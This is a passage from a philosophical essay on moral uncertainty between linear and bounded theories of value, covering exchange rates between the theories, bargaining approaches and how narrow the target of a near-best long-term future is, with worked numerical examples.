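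Moorhouse and MacAskill's pairwise method starts from choices on which two theories plainly agree. The linear theory and the theory without a floor agree about every trade-off that involves only bads, so it seems natural to equate the value of bads on both. In the table, this means multiplying all the linear scores by 10,000. The two bounded theories agree about every choice between good futures, so their ceilings should match. The distance from extinction to the best future then counts 10,000 times as much on the linear theory as on either bounded theory. Someone could instead equate the value of the first star system of good living on the linear and bounded theories, but that would raise this ratio to nearly 10²².

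Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any rule tied to the best or worst feasible future, because such a rule depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If someone at the time had been considering a plan to fill a thousand star systems with happy people, the extinction-to-best rule would have cut the plan's linear value to less than a billionth of what it was, without changing its bounded value. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make the linear theory nearly irrelevant to a plan whose effects have not changed.

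Variance normalisation avoids this objection only if the probability distribution stays fixed when the news arrives. Gustafsson finds a fixed distribution implausible, because it would make what a person ought to do now depend on probabilities she held in the past. Baker objects more broadly to rules designed to give equally credible theories an equal say. He imagines someone split between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe people in need and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises everyone to take it easy. If both had an equal say, she would have as much reason to go bowling as to help the poor, even though far more is at stake if Singer is right.

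Every rule has problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that, under the most plausible rules, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear theory than on the bounded ones.

### Safety against upside

They show how much the rule can matter by comparing two options.

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
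| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the near-best future scores 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible future. With a third of the credence on each theory, the illustrative scores give these expected values. Each rule uses its own units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
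| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Under variance normalisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the options almost level, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

The figure of −333 comes almost entirely from a 10 per cent chance of dystopia on the theory without a floor, so it reveals little about the ceiling. To isolate the ceiling, drop that theory and replace the dystopia with extinction. The upside-focused option is then worth 0.7 on both remaining theories. The safety-focused option is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 on the bounded theory and about 0.05 on the linear one. If *p* is the credence in the linear theory, the options tie under the extinction-to-best rule when

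0.77 × (1 − *p*) + 0.05 × *p* = 0.7

At an exchange rate of 1, this gives a tipping point of *p* = 0.07/0.72, or about 9.7 per cent. The tipping point falls to 2.6 per cent at a rate of 4 and to about one in 90,000 at a rate of 10,000. Someone with 5 per cent credence in the linear theory should therefore choose safety at a rate of 1 and upside at a rate of 4.

Now suppose every outcome is cosmic. The safety-focused option gives a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 95 per cent chance of *f* = 0.1. The upside-focused option gives a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 30 per cent chance of the second. Both options are worth almost 1 on the bounded theory, but on the linear theory the safety-focused option is worth 0.145 and the upside-focused option 0.73. The exchange rate multiplies this difference of 0.585 by some positive number, which can't turn the gain into a loss,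 so the upside-focused option is better under all four rules.

Discovering a billion times more galaxies wouldn't change this. Even where the two theories conflict, as they did over bliss and friendship, dividing *l* by a billion would leave it far above the tipping point of 4 × 10⁻²² on the slow curve. But in mixed choices such as Strong World Government, much smaller changes in the rate can reverse the answer.

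### Following the likeliest theory

Some philosophers would rather avoid exchange rates. The simplest way is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, a policy known as My Favourite Theory. In its plain form, it allows the officer to pick the worse draft if her favourite theory has a hard cap. Gustafsson mentions more complicated versions for handling ties, which he developed with Torpman. A version that passed ties to the next most likely theory would use the linear theory to break the tie.

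Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but has since found an argument against it. Suppose the officer is evenly split between the bounded and linear theories. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though she can't predict which. She will then choose between a bold grant, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a cautious grant, worth 4 on both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will always make the bold grant. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper supports it, so her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always making the cautious grant would give 4.

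Her policy is therefore worse on each theory, so judging it worse doesn't require an exchange rate between them. Gustafsson shows that the same problem affects rules that rescale the theories for every decision, including range and variance normalisation when based only on the available options. A person who keeps one exchange rate for all her decisions avoids the problem, which is a reason to fix a rate even if she can't say which one is correct.

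### Delegates who bargain

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a marketplace. They begin with a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose her credences are 60 and 40 per cent, and each theory rates a dollar to its own charity as five times as valuable as a dollar to the other. If both theories' values are measured on the same scale, maximising expected value means giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split her money 60 to 40.

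In Kaczmarek and colleagues' model, each theory has a delegate who owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Delegates strike a deal only if both sides gain. If one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, their spending cancels out, so both do better by agreeing to buy malaria nets. The model chooses among possible deals using Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what would happen without a deal. Multiplying one theory's scale by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best deal unchanged, so the method needs no exchange rate between the theories' scales.

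The delegate for a saturated bounded theory doesn't care how a quality choice turns out. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar delegate in the case of George, who can spend his savings on his dream car or on malaria nets. He has some credence in a theory that requires him to give the money away, and more in common-sense morality, which permits either. The common-sense delegate has nothing to gain from a deal, so the Nash product is zero whatever the two delegates agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may give either everything or only the share that matches his credence in the demanding theory.

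By the same reasoning, the officer may let the linear theory choose her draft but doesn't have to. This seems too lenient. George has a reason to keep some of the money because he wants the car, but nobody has a reason to prefer the draft with *f* = 0.1, which is worse on one theory and no better on the other. One of Nash's own conditions forbids choosing such an option when the better one is available.

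The indifferent delegate has no reason to oppose the linear one, but she could still ask for something in return. Unlike the demanding theory's delegate in George's case, the linear delegate has something to offer, such as her support for the next asteroid telescope. Kaczmarek and colleagues report an example of this kind of exchange from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the decision about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the decision about killing does. If she treats the decisions separately, each becomes a coin toss. If she treats them as a package, bargaining leads her to let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, so each theory gets its way where it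 has most at stake.

A package for the officer would let the linear theory choose the draft and give the bounded theory more influence over the telescope. The linear theory would therefore lose some influence over survival choices, but the ranking of the drafts would stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that any package smaller than a plan for an entire life is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now, and a foundation officer can decide on a year's grants together.

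Bargaining works less well when the bounded delegate has only a tiny preference. Suppose the bounded theory counts only friendship and knowledge, the linear theory counts only bliss, and the officer's credences are 0.7 and 0.3. Without a deal, the delegates divide the reachable star systems 70 to 30. No deal about star systems alone can help both, because whatever one gains the other loses, so the linear share stays at 0.3. Yet on the slow curve, a single galaxy would bring the bounded score within 5 × 10⁻¹³ of its ceiling. The marketplace protects the tiny remainder as firmly as it would protect half the value of the future, because it doesn't take into account how much is at stake on each theory. Both delegates can gain only from a deal that also covers something else, such as the chance of survival. The bounded delegate should give up all but one galaxy for any increase in that chance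 above about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

### A galaxy in reserve

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) proposes this kind of division between real groups of people. Those with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and total utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. Both groups end up with almost everything they could want, even if one is much smaller than the other.

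A bounded theory needs very little.

| Reserve | Linear share given up | Gap to the ceiling, slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 star systems | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 |
| One average galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Half the reachable universe | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

Even on the logarithmic curve, which closes the gap far more slowly, one galaxy scores about 0.984 and the whole reachable universe about 0.991. A person who gives any real credence to both theories therefore has strong reason to set aside one galaxy for the bounded theory's goods, but almost no reason to set aside half the universe. If she divided the galaxies in proportion to her credences, she would waste most of what the linear theory values for differences too small to matter.

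The reserve is enough only if the other galaxies contain little that the bounded theory counts as bad. Forethought also warns that a group that doesn't mind cruelty to animals could extract resources from one that does by threatening to be cruel to them. If such threats were carried out even occasionally, they could destroy much of the value of the future on many theories.

There is much less room for trade between two linear theories than between a linear theory and a bounded one. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Each would gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. The same resources could serve rival linear theories if some *hybrid good*, such as beings who are both blissful and wise, achieved nearly all of what is valuable on each theory. Forethought doubts that this would often happen,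 because the most efficient way to produce value on one linear theory is probably a poor way to produce it on another.

Timing also matters, because people with quasilinear preferences might settle today for enough to satisfy their bounded desires but would be much harder to please once they were enormously rich.

### Trading away a small universe

Delegates could also have made deals before anyone knew how large the universe was. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) suggests that total utilitarians, and the part of a morally uncertain person that leans towards total utilitarianism, might have reason to act as if they had traded influence in a universe as small as ours for influence in universes with far more resources.

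Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to contain 10²² or 10⁴⁰ star systems, and a linear delegate and a rival each control half of it in either case. If the linear delegate trades her half of the small universe for one extra percentage point of the large one, she loses 2.5 × 10²¹ star systems in expectation and gains 5 × 10³⁷, so she should accept. If the universe then turns out to be small and the deal binds her, she has no say left.

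Nobody made the deal, and Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded. A delegate who already knows that the universe is small only loses by honouring the deal. The best reply is that a delegate with a policy of backing out whenever she lost could never have found anyone to trade with, and would have done worse in expectation before the size of the universe was known.

Even if such deals are binding, another delegate has to want what the linear theory's delegate offers. The delegate of a saturated bounded theory would gain almost nothing from control over distant galaxies and would much rather have influence over survival, which is worth up to *b* to her. A trade between her and the linear theory's delegate would therefore take away the linear theory's influence over asteroid telescopes and leave it in charge of the rules for star systems. Dai's argument applies to choices about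 quality only through theories on which those choices still matter. For example, a delegate for the saturation view would gladly trade for the right to choose between endless copies and a varied future, and the officer would then back the varied future whatever the exchange rate.

Adding the theories together can give a similar result without a deal. Suppose the officer sets her exchange rate so that the difference in value between extinction and the best future in the *large* universe counts equally on both theories. In our small universe, *l* is then about 10⁻¹⁸ of *b* at equal credences. That is far too little to affect a normal survival choice, but it is 2,500 times the tipping point for the bliss and friendship case on the slow curve. For the bounded theory to outweigh the linear one in that case, the large universe would need more than about 2.5 × 10⁴³ star systems, and no size would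 be enough if the bounded theory had a hard cap.

Dai next suggests that people who care about vast stakes should look for ways to influence larger universes, such as one in which someone is running ours as a simulation. He says he isn't sure whether this is a form of *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an astronomical reward that you can't quite rule out.

### Is it fanatical to let the linear theory decide?

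The same suspicion applies to any method that lets an improbable theory decide because so much is at stake if it is true. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts this result and argues that a morally uncertain person should act like a fanatic. Suppose value is as likely to be bounded as unbounded. A prize of 10 billion units of value if value is unbounded seems better than a prize of 50,000 units if it is bounded. If value is unbounded, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value is better than the 10 billion units. So this chance is also better than the 50,000 units.

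Michael O'Connor objects in the comments that this assumes a common scale across theories. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a few clear comparisons would be enough. But the exchange rate between the theories determines which comparisons are clear. Under the extinction-to-best rule, 10 billion units on the linear theory might be a negligible fraction of the best feasible future, while 50,000 units on the bounded theory might be close to its ceiling.

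The rate also determines how small a chance of the best feasible future the mixture will accept in exchange for risking extinction. Suppose a person has equal credence in both theories and can give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. At a rate of 1, she should take the gamble only if the chance of the best future is at least 40 per cent. At a rate of 10,000, a chance of one in 12,500 is enough. People who adopted a bounded theory because they would refuse such gambles have good reason to object to the higher rate.

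Their complaint doesn't carry over to the officer's two drafts. Each draft leads reliably to its own linear share, so the only small probability involved is her credence in the linear theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is confident that she should pay to save a child's life, but who also has a slight credence in a religion on which converting someone saves a soul from damnation. It would be disturbing if that slight credence made her abandon the child. Suppose instead that she is choosing between two charities that save equally many children, one of which also saves souls if the religion is true. If she lets her slight credence break the tie, just as many children are saved. The officer's choice is like this second one, because securing the linear gain means losing nothing, or about 10⁻²², on the bounded theory.

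Some quality choices involve long shots. Suppose one draft guarantees *f* = 0.0005, while another gives a one in 1,000 chance of *f* = 1 and otherwise leads to *f* = 0.000001. The mixture favours the gamble, even though it will almost certainly lead to the smaller share. But even a millionth of the reachable universe would hold 10¹⁶ utopias' worth of good living, so losing the gamble would be far less bad than losing the whole future. The possible gain is also limited, since *f* can't exceed 1.

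What Baker calls *amplifications* create a subtler version of the problem. An amplified theory ranks every option exactly as the original does, for the same reasons, but multiplies all the stakes by some number. Baker argues that we can't rule out even extreme amplifications, because so little distinguishes them from the original. Amplifying the linear theory doesn't affect the officer's ranking of her drafts, but amplifying the bounded theory could if the two theories count different goods. With a credence of one in a million in a bounded theory amplified 10³⁰ times, a difference of 2.1 × 10⁻²² becomes an expected difference of about 210, far more than the ordinary linear theory could contribute.

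A theory with a hard cap avoids this problem because it assigns zero difference in value between the futures, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. For a bounded theory that always rises, the officer needs to treat amplified versions of both theories alike. If she gives an equally amplified linear theory the same credence of one in a million, it contributes more than 10²¹ times as much as the amplified bounded theory, so the linear theory again determines the choice. She would need a special reason to believe that the stakes are enormous only on the bounded theory, and a ceiling on value seems unlikely to provide one.

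## How narrow the target is when both theories count

Before the foundation officer pays to promote either draft, she might ask how well surviving civilisations usually turn out. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large, they navigate well, or they can send out several boats. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on it (they suggest under 1 per cent), and *easygoing* if such futures are likely. These probabilities assume that civilisation survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about what is best. A mostly-great future could therefore be likely even on a fussy theory, if later generations steer towards it.

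### Counting from extinction and counting from survival

A narrow target could mean that few futures are mostly great, on a scale where extinction counts as zero, or that most surviving civilisations fall far short of what they could have achieved. The two claims are nearly equivalent on the linear theory, because a universe put to poor use is worth little more than an empty one, but on the mixture one can be true without the other.

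A saturated future with linear share *f* is worth *b* + *l*·*f*, and the best feasible future is worth *b* + *l*. So

fraction of the best feasible value = (*b* + *l*·*f*) / (*b* + *l*)

value still to gain = *l* × (1 − *f*)

The bounded weight *b* appears only in the first formula. On the linear theory alone, a future with *f* = 0.02 has 2 per cent of the best feasible value. If the bounded theory is included with *b* = *l*, the same future has 51 per cent and counts as mostly great. In both cases, its people could still gain 0.98 × *l* by using their resources better.

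The two measures matter for different decisions. Under the gamble definition of value, a score of 51 per cent means that a guarantee of this future is slightly better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. On the linear theory alone, even a 3 per cent chance of the best future would be better than the guarantee. The officer can therefore use the first measure to judge how much extinction risk a better future is worth. Her choice between drafts involves no extinction risk, so only the second measure matters there. Learning that both drafts lead to mostly-great futures would give her no reason to care less about which one people adopt.

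### The thresholds

Setting the fraction to at least 0.5 and solving for *f* gives the condition for a saturated future to be mostly great:

*f* ≥ ½ × (1 − *b*/*l*)

Setting it to at least 0.9 gives the condition for a near-best future:

*f* ≥ 0.9 − 0.1 × *b*/*l*

| *b*/*l* | Lowest *f* for a mostly-great future | Lowest *f* for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear theory alone) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
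| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Once *b* is as large as *l*, every saturated future is mostly great, because *b* is at least half of *b* + *l*. The near-best threshold hardly moves as *b* rises to *l*, and it reaches zero only when *b* is nine times *l*. If the stakes are equal on both theories, the officer would have to be 90 per cent confident in the bounded theory before every saturated future counted as near-best.

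The 50 per cent line is a convention, so the point where *b* equals *l* doesn't mean much. If Moorhouse and MacAskill had drawn the line at 60 per cent, a future would need *f* of at least 0.2 at equal weights. The formulas cover only saturated futures. A civilisation gets less than *b* if it never leaves its solar system or has enough misery to matter on the bounded theory.

### Why common-sense utopia scores 0.53

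Common-sense utopia is not saturated, so it has to earn its score differently. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of two bounded theories and a linear one, all with equal credence, the average of the utopia's three scores is

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.533

This makes the utopia mostly great, but only just. It gets 0.8 of *b* and almost nothing from *l*, so it reaches the halfway mark only if *b* is at least 5/3 of *l*. Here *b* is twice *l*, because two of the three theories are bounded. A cosmic civilisation that wasted nearly everything would do better, at 0.67, as long as it saturated both bounded theories.

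The utopia would drop below half if the bounded theories gave it less than 0.75, and Moorhouse and MacAskill have a reason to suspect that people overrate it. Someone who thinks a better job would make her life almost perfect may get the job and find plenty more to want. People living in the utopia might likewise come to see how much better it could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the comparison has limits, because a society can lose most of its possible value without anyone in it feeling discontented. Its people might even have engineered their own desires to be easy to satisfy.

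Given the score of 0.53, it may seem odd that Moorhouse and MacAskill still describe the fairest ways of handling this uncertainty as fussy. Their reason is the exchange rate, which they tentatively think should put more at stake on the linear theory. If the distance from extinction to the best feasible future counts *r* times as much on the linear theory, the utopia's score is

1.6 / (2 + *r*)

This falls below half once *r* exceeds 1.2, to about 0.27 when *r* is 4 and 0.00016 when *r* is 10,000. But at equal stakes the mixture in their example isn't fussy by their definition, because every saturated future passes the halfway mark. So whether the target stays narrow under uncertainty between the theories depends on the exchange rate.

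### Value as a product of five factors

The officer also needs to know how *f* is distributed to work out what share of futures clears a threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product, so that one serious flaw ruins an otherwise excellent future. In their example, five scores are between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03. The six scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

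The present world has serious flaws. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People who reject that judgement often see some other catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and many socialists point to extreme inequality. Future societies will face similar questions with no obviously safe answer. Giving digital beings too few rights could be a disaster. But if they had full voting rights, their fast-growing populations could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance.

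In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of a surviving future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and the median is about 0.009. The probability that the product exceeds some number *t* is

1 − *t* × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + *x*⁴/24), where *x* = −ln *t*

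Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this example. On the linear theory alone, a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.24, and about 1.5 per cent of futures reach it. If *l* = 2*b*, the threshold drops to 0.12 and about 6 per cent reach it. But their formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64, which makes the target narrower.

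| Weights | Mostly-great futures | Near-best futures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory alone | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| *l* = 2*b* | 4% | 0.04% |
| *l* = *b* | 100% | 0.06% |

The bounded theory makes the first target far wider but barely widens the second. It also leaves the room for improvement unchanged. The average *f* among surviving futures is about 0.05 in every row, so a typical civilisation could still gain about 95 per cent of *l*.

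The exchange rate can undo most of this widening. Suppose the officer has equal credence in the two theories, puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, and rescales the theories to have equal variance. The standard deviation is 0.4 on the bounded theory but only about 0.08 on the linear one, so the rescaling makes *l* about five times *b*. The share of mostly-great futures then falls from 100 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The mixture would be fussy by the 1 per cent standard only if *l* were more than about 7.6 times *b*.

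These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, about 95 per cent of futures would be mostly great on the linear theory alone. The model also treats the factors as independent, but a society wise enough to get one question right may get the others right as well. If all five factors always had the same value, that share would be 13 per cent instead of 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to wealth, which is distributed roughly as a product of many factors would be, and to people whose lives go well except for chronic pain or severe depression. These cases make a product plausible, but they don't show that a future society is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9 on each factor.

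The table also assumes that the bounded theory saturates whatever values the five factors take. This is reasonable if the theory adds up good living across 10²² star systems, because scale then makes up for low quality. It is less reasonable if some of the factors are qualities of the whole civilisation, such as its diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future of happy, free clones, which might fall far short even on a theory that doesn't otherwise require great size. If the bounded theory multiplies the same five factors and scale can't compensate, then *B* = *f*, the fraction of the best feasible value is also *f*, and adding the bounded theory doesn't widen the target.

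### How unequal the uses of resources are

The other way to estimate *f* is to ask how much more value the best use of resources produces than other uses. Suppose a civilisation uses everything within reach, but the best use would yield *k* times as much value per unit of resources as the one it has chosen. Then *f* = 1/*k*, and when *b* is less than *l*, the future is mostly great only if

*k* ≤ 2 / (1 − *b*/*l*)

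On the linear theory alone, the civilisation's choice can be at most 2 times worse than the best. The limit rises to 4 when *b* is half of *l* and to 20 when *b* is 0.9 of *l*. The more weight the bounded theory has, the more unequal the uses of resources must be to keep the target narrow.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few likely uses would come within a factor of two of the best. They argue that, on a linear theory, there is probably a single arrangement of matter and energy that a civilisation should copy as often as it can. It might be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a moment of bliss. People who aren't looking for this arrangement are unlikely to hit on it, or on anything nearly as good.

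*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a much stronger claim, which MacAskill and Assadi call *Extremity of the Best*. The claim is that, among likely uses, the average efficiency of ordinary ones is less than a thousandth of the average for the best ones. The best uses are those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient of all. The ordinary uses are all those with positive value, except those that reach 90 per cent of the efficiency at the 99.9th percentile. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim. MacAskill can consistently hold both positions, since someone may doubt that the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones and still think they are more than twice as good.

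MacAskill and Assadi first explain why the stronger claim doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Future people won't choose among arrangements at random. Car manufacturers succeed even though almost no way of arranging metal and rubber makes a working car. Some future groups will probably try to produce as much value as they can, which makes very efficient uses more likely than they would be under random choice. There may also be a physical limit on efficiency. If experiences depend on computation, for instance, the amount of computation a unit of energy can power limits how much experience it can support.

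### Evidence from pleasure and pain

The most direct data come from a small survey. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, $1.75 each to recall their three most intense pleasures and three most intense pains. The workers wrote about the most intense of each, rated the experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top one was than the second.

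Of the 110 people who responded, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy excluded 13 as likely bots or people who hadn't taken the survey seriously. After they removed unclear or inconsistent estimates, 77 answers remained for each of pleasure and pain. The median ratio was 2 for both. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain, and the highest were 99 and 50. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had already excluded ratios of 100 or more, which may have been figures of speech. If intensity kept halving from one experience to the next, six or seven steps would reduce it by a factor of about 100. In simulations, a lognormal distribution, which arises when many factors multiply, matched the pattern of answers better than a bell curve.

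The same people's slider ratings suggest much smaller differences. The median rating was 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the second, a ratio of about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people squeeze a wide range of intense experiences into the top of the scale. But people may exaggerate when asked for a multiple, and some clearly found the questions confusing. Seven of the estimates for pleasure were between 0 and 1, which, taken literally, would make the second most intense pleasure stronger than the first. Of the 77 people left in the pleasure sample, 13 rated their second most intense pleasure higher on the slider. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge the risk of hyperbole and recommend a larger survey.

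Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only how experiences vary within human lives, not how much value each produces per unit of resources. A median ratio of 2 is also far below 1,000. On the linear theory alone, though, a factor of 2 is enough to matter. If two experiences use the same resources and one is twice as valuable, a civilisation that filled the universe with the less valuable one would be exactly on the mostly-great line.

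Research on perception seems at first to favour a narrower spread. Under the Weber–Fechner law, felt intensity grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a sound's power adds about the same amount of loudness. Berkovich and Meiran (2023), in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, found that pleasant feelings, but not unpleasant ones, follow the related Weber's law, which says that the smallest noticeable change is a fixed proportion of the starting level. Their follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, reports that both kinds do, but that the result depends on how researchers ask the question. PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law* notes that the first study used a very small group, almost all young women, and that pictures can produce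 only a limited range of emotion.

If pleasure grows only with the logarithm of its causes, adding resources to one source of pleasure soon brings little extra. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the law could hold for each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and both may be vastly better than eating ice cream. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that people's *ratings* are logarithmic compressions of what they feel. If so, moving from 8 to 9 on a pain scale could mean a far larger increase in pain than moving from 2 to 3. Weber's law can therefore support either side, depending on whether the compression happens between stimulus and feeling or between feeling and report.

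MacAskill and Assadi also consider what people would choose. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years no better or worse than being unconscious. Choosing the guarantee suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as your own best moments. But it may only show that you dislike long odds, as people who favour a bounded theory do. Their other choice, which involves no gamble, is between the same ten good years and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the decade. Preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your best moments.

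Most people would probably take the ten years, but none of them has felt the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi add that evolution didn't shape humans for wellbeing. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in minutes, while nothing can improve them as much in so short a time, which may be why terrible pain is easier to cause than great joy. Minds with a different history might be capable of far greater joy.

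All this evidence concerns experience. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the spread depends on whether a being with stronger desires gains more when they are satisfied, which requires a way to compare different minds. If beauty is valuable in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of it is worth a thousand ordinary sunsets. So agnosticism about the thousandfold claim seems right. A gap of more than a factor of 2 is much more plausible, and on the linear theory alone it is enough to make the target narrow. The evidence for a narrow target is weakest where *b* is close to *l*, because only very large gaps would then keep most saturated futures from being mostly great.

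Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about whether the spread is large should make the expected spread large. The size of this effect depends on which value one holds fixed. Suppose ordinary uses are equally likely to be worth a tenth or a thousandth of the best use. If the best use has the same value in both cases, ordinary uses are worth about 5 per cent of it on average. If ordinary uses have the same value in both cases, the best use is worth 505 times as much on average, so ordinary uses are worth only about 0.2 per cent of that average.

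MacAskill and Assadi warn against the second method. Anyone who takes seriously a view on which the best use is a thousand times better should also give some credence to a view on which it is 100,000 times better, and to even more extreme views. If their credence falls less than a hundredfold each time the ratio rises a hundredfold, each view adds more to the expected value of the best use than the one before, and the total has no limit.

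### When linear theories disagree about the best use

The discussion so far has assumed one linear theory with one best use of resources. Suppose instead that the officer divides the linear weight *l* among three theories. The first counts only pleasure (40 per cent of the weight), the second only friendship and knowledge (35 per cent), and the third only satisfied desires (25 per cent). The table scores each use of resources under each theory from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most value per unit that the theory allows.

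| Use of resources | Pleasure | Friendship and knowledge | Satisfied desires | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure bliss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Deep friendship and learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Strong desires, fully satisfied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rich, balanced lives | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Because all three theories are linear, the linear part of the mixture favours giving every star system to the use with the highest weighted score, here balanced lives, even if its lead is tiny. If any of the three theories is true, the resulting universe achieves 45 per cent of the value possible on that theory and is certain not to be mostly great.

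If the weights match her credences, filling the universe with bliss would give a 40 per cent chance of a perfect result and a 60 per cent chance of a worthless one. A person who wanted the best chance of a mostly-great future on the true linear theory would choose bliss, although its expected share is lower. Dividing the star systems 40, 35 and 25 among the three specialised uses would be worse than either option, with an expected share of only 0.345 and a maximum share of 0.4.

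If the balanced lives scored 0.39 on each theory instead of 0.45, the mixture would rank bliss above them. By following that ranking, the officer would make the universe's entire linear value depend on a theory that the officer thinks is probably false.

Disagreement also changes the thresholds. Let *m* be the highest weighted linear score that any future can reach, which is 0.45 in the table. The best feasible future on the mixture is now worth only *b* + *l*·*m*, so a saturated future is mostly great if its weighted score is at least

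½ × (*m* − *b*/*l*)

Every saturated future now qualifies once *b* reaches 0.45 of *l*, whereas with a single linear theory *b* had to equal *l*. The target is wider only because the standard is lower, since a future can be the best feasible one on the mixture and still achieve less than half the possible value on whichever linear theory is true.

The problem gets worse if one theory's ideal is bad according to another. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on a critical-level theory, because each life might contain too little wellbeing to reach the critical level. Suppose the bliss in the table consisted of such lives, and a critical-level theory with 35 per cent of the weight replaced the theory of friendship and knowledge. If the critical-level theory scored this bliss at −1, the weighted score of bliss would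 fall from 0.40 to 0.05.

Finding out which theory is true would be worth far more than any of these compromises. If people learned the answer before committing the star systems, and acted on it, the expected linear share in the original table would rise from 0.45 to 1. Even a 10 per cent chance of this would be worth 0.055 × *l*, whatever the size of *b*. One danger Moorhouse and MacAskill list is that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so without much reflection. The officer therefore has a reason to prefer a draft that lets people postpone most of the division, provided the delay doesn't make war more likely and later generations would use the time to think.
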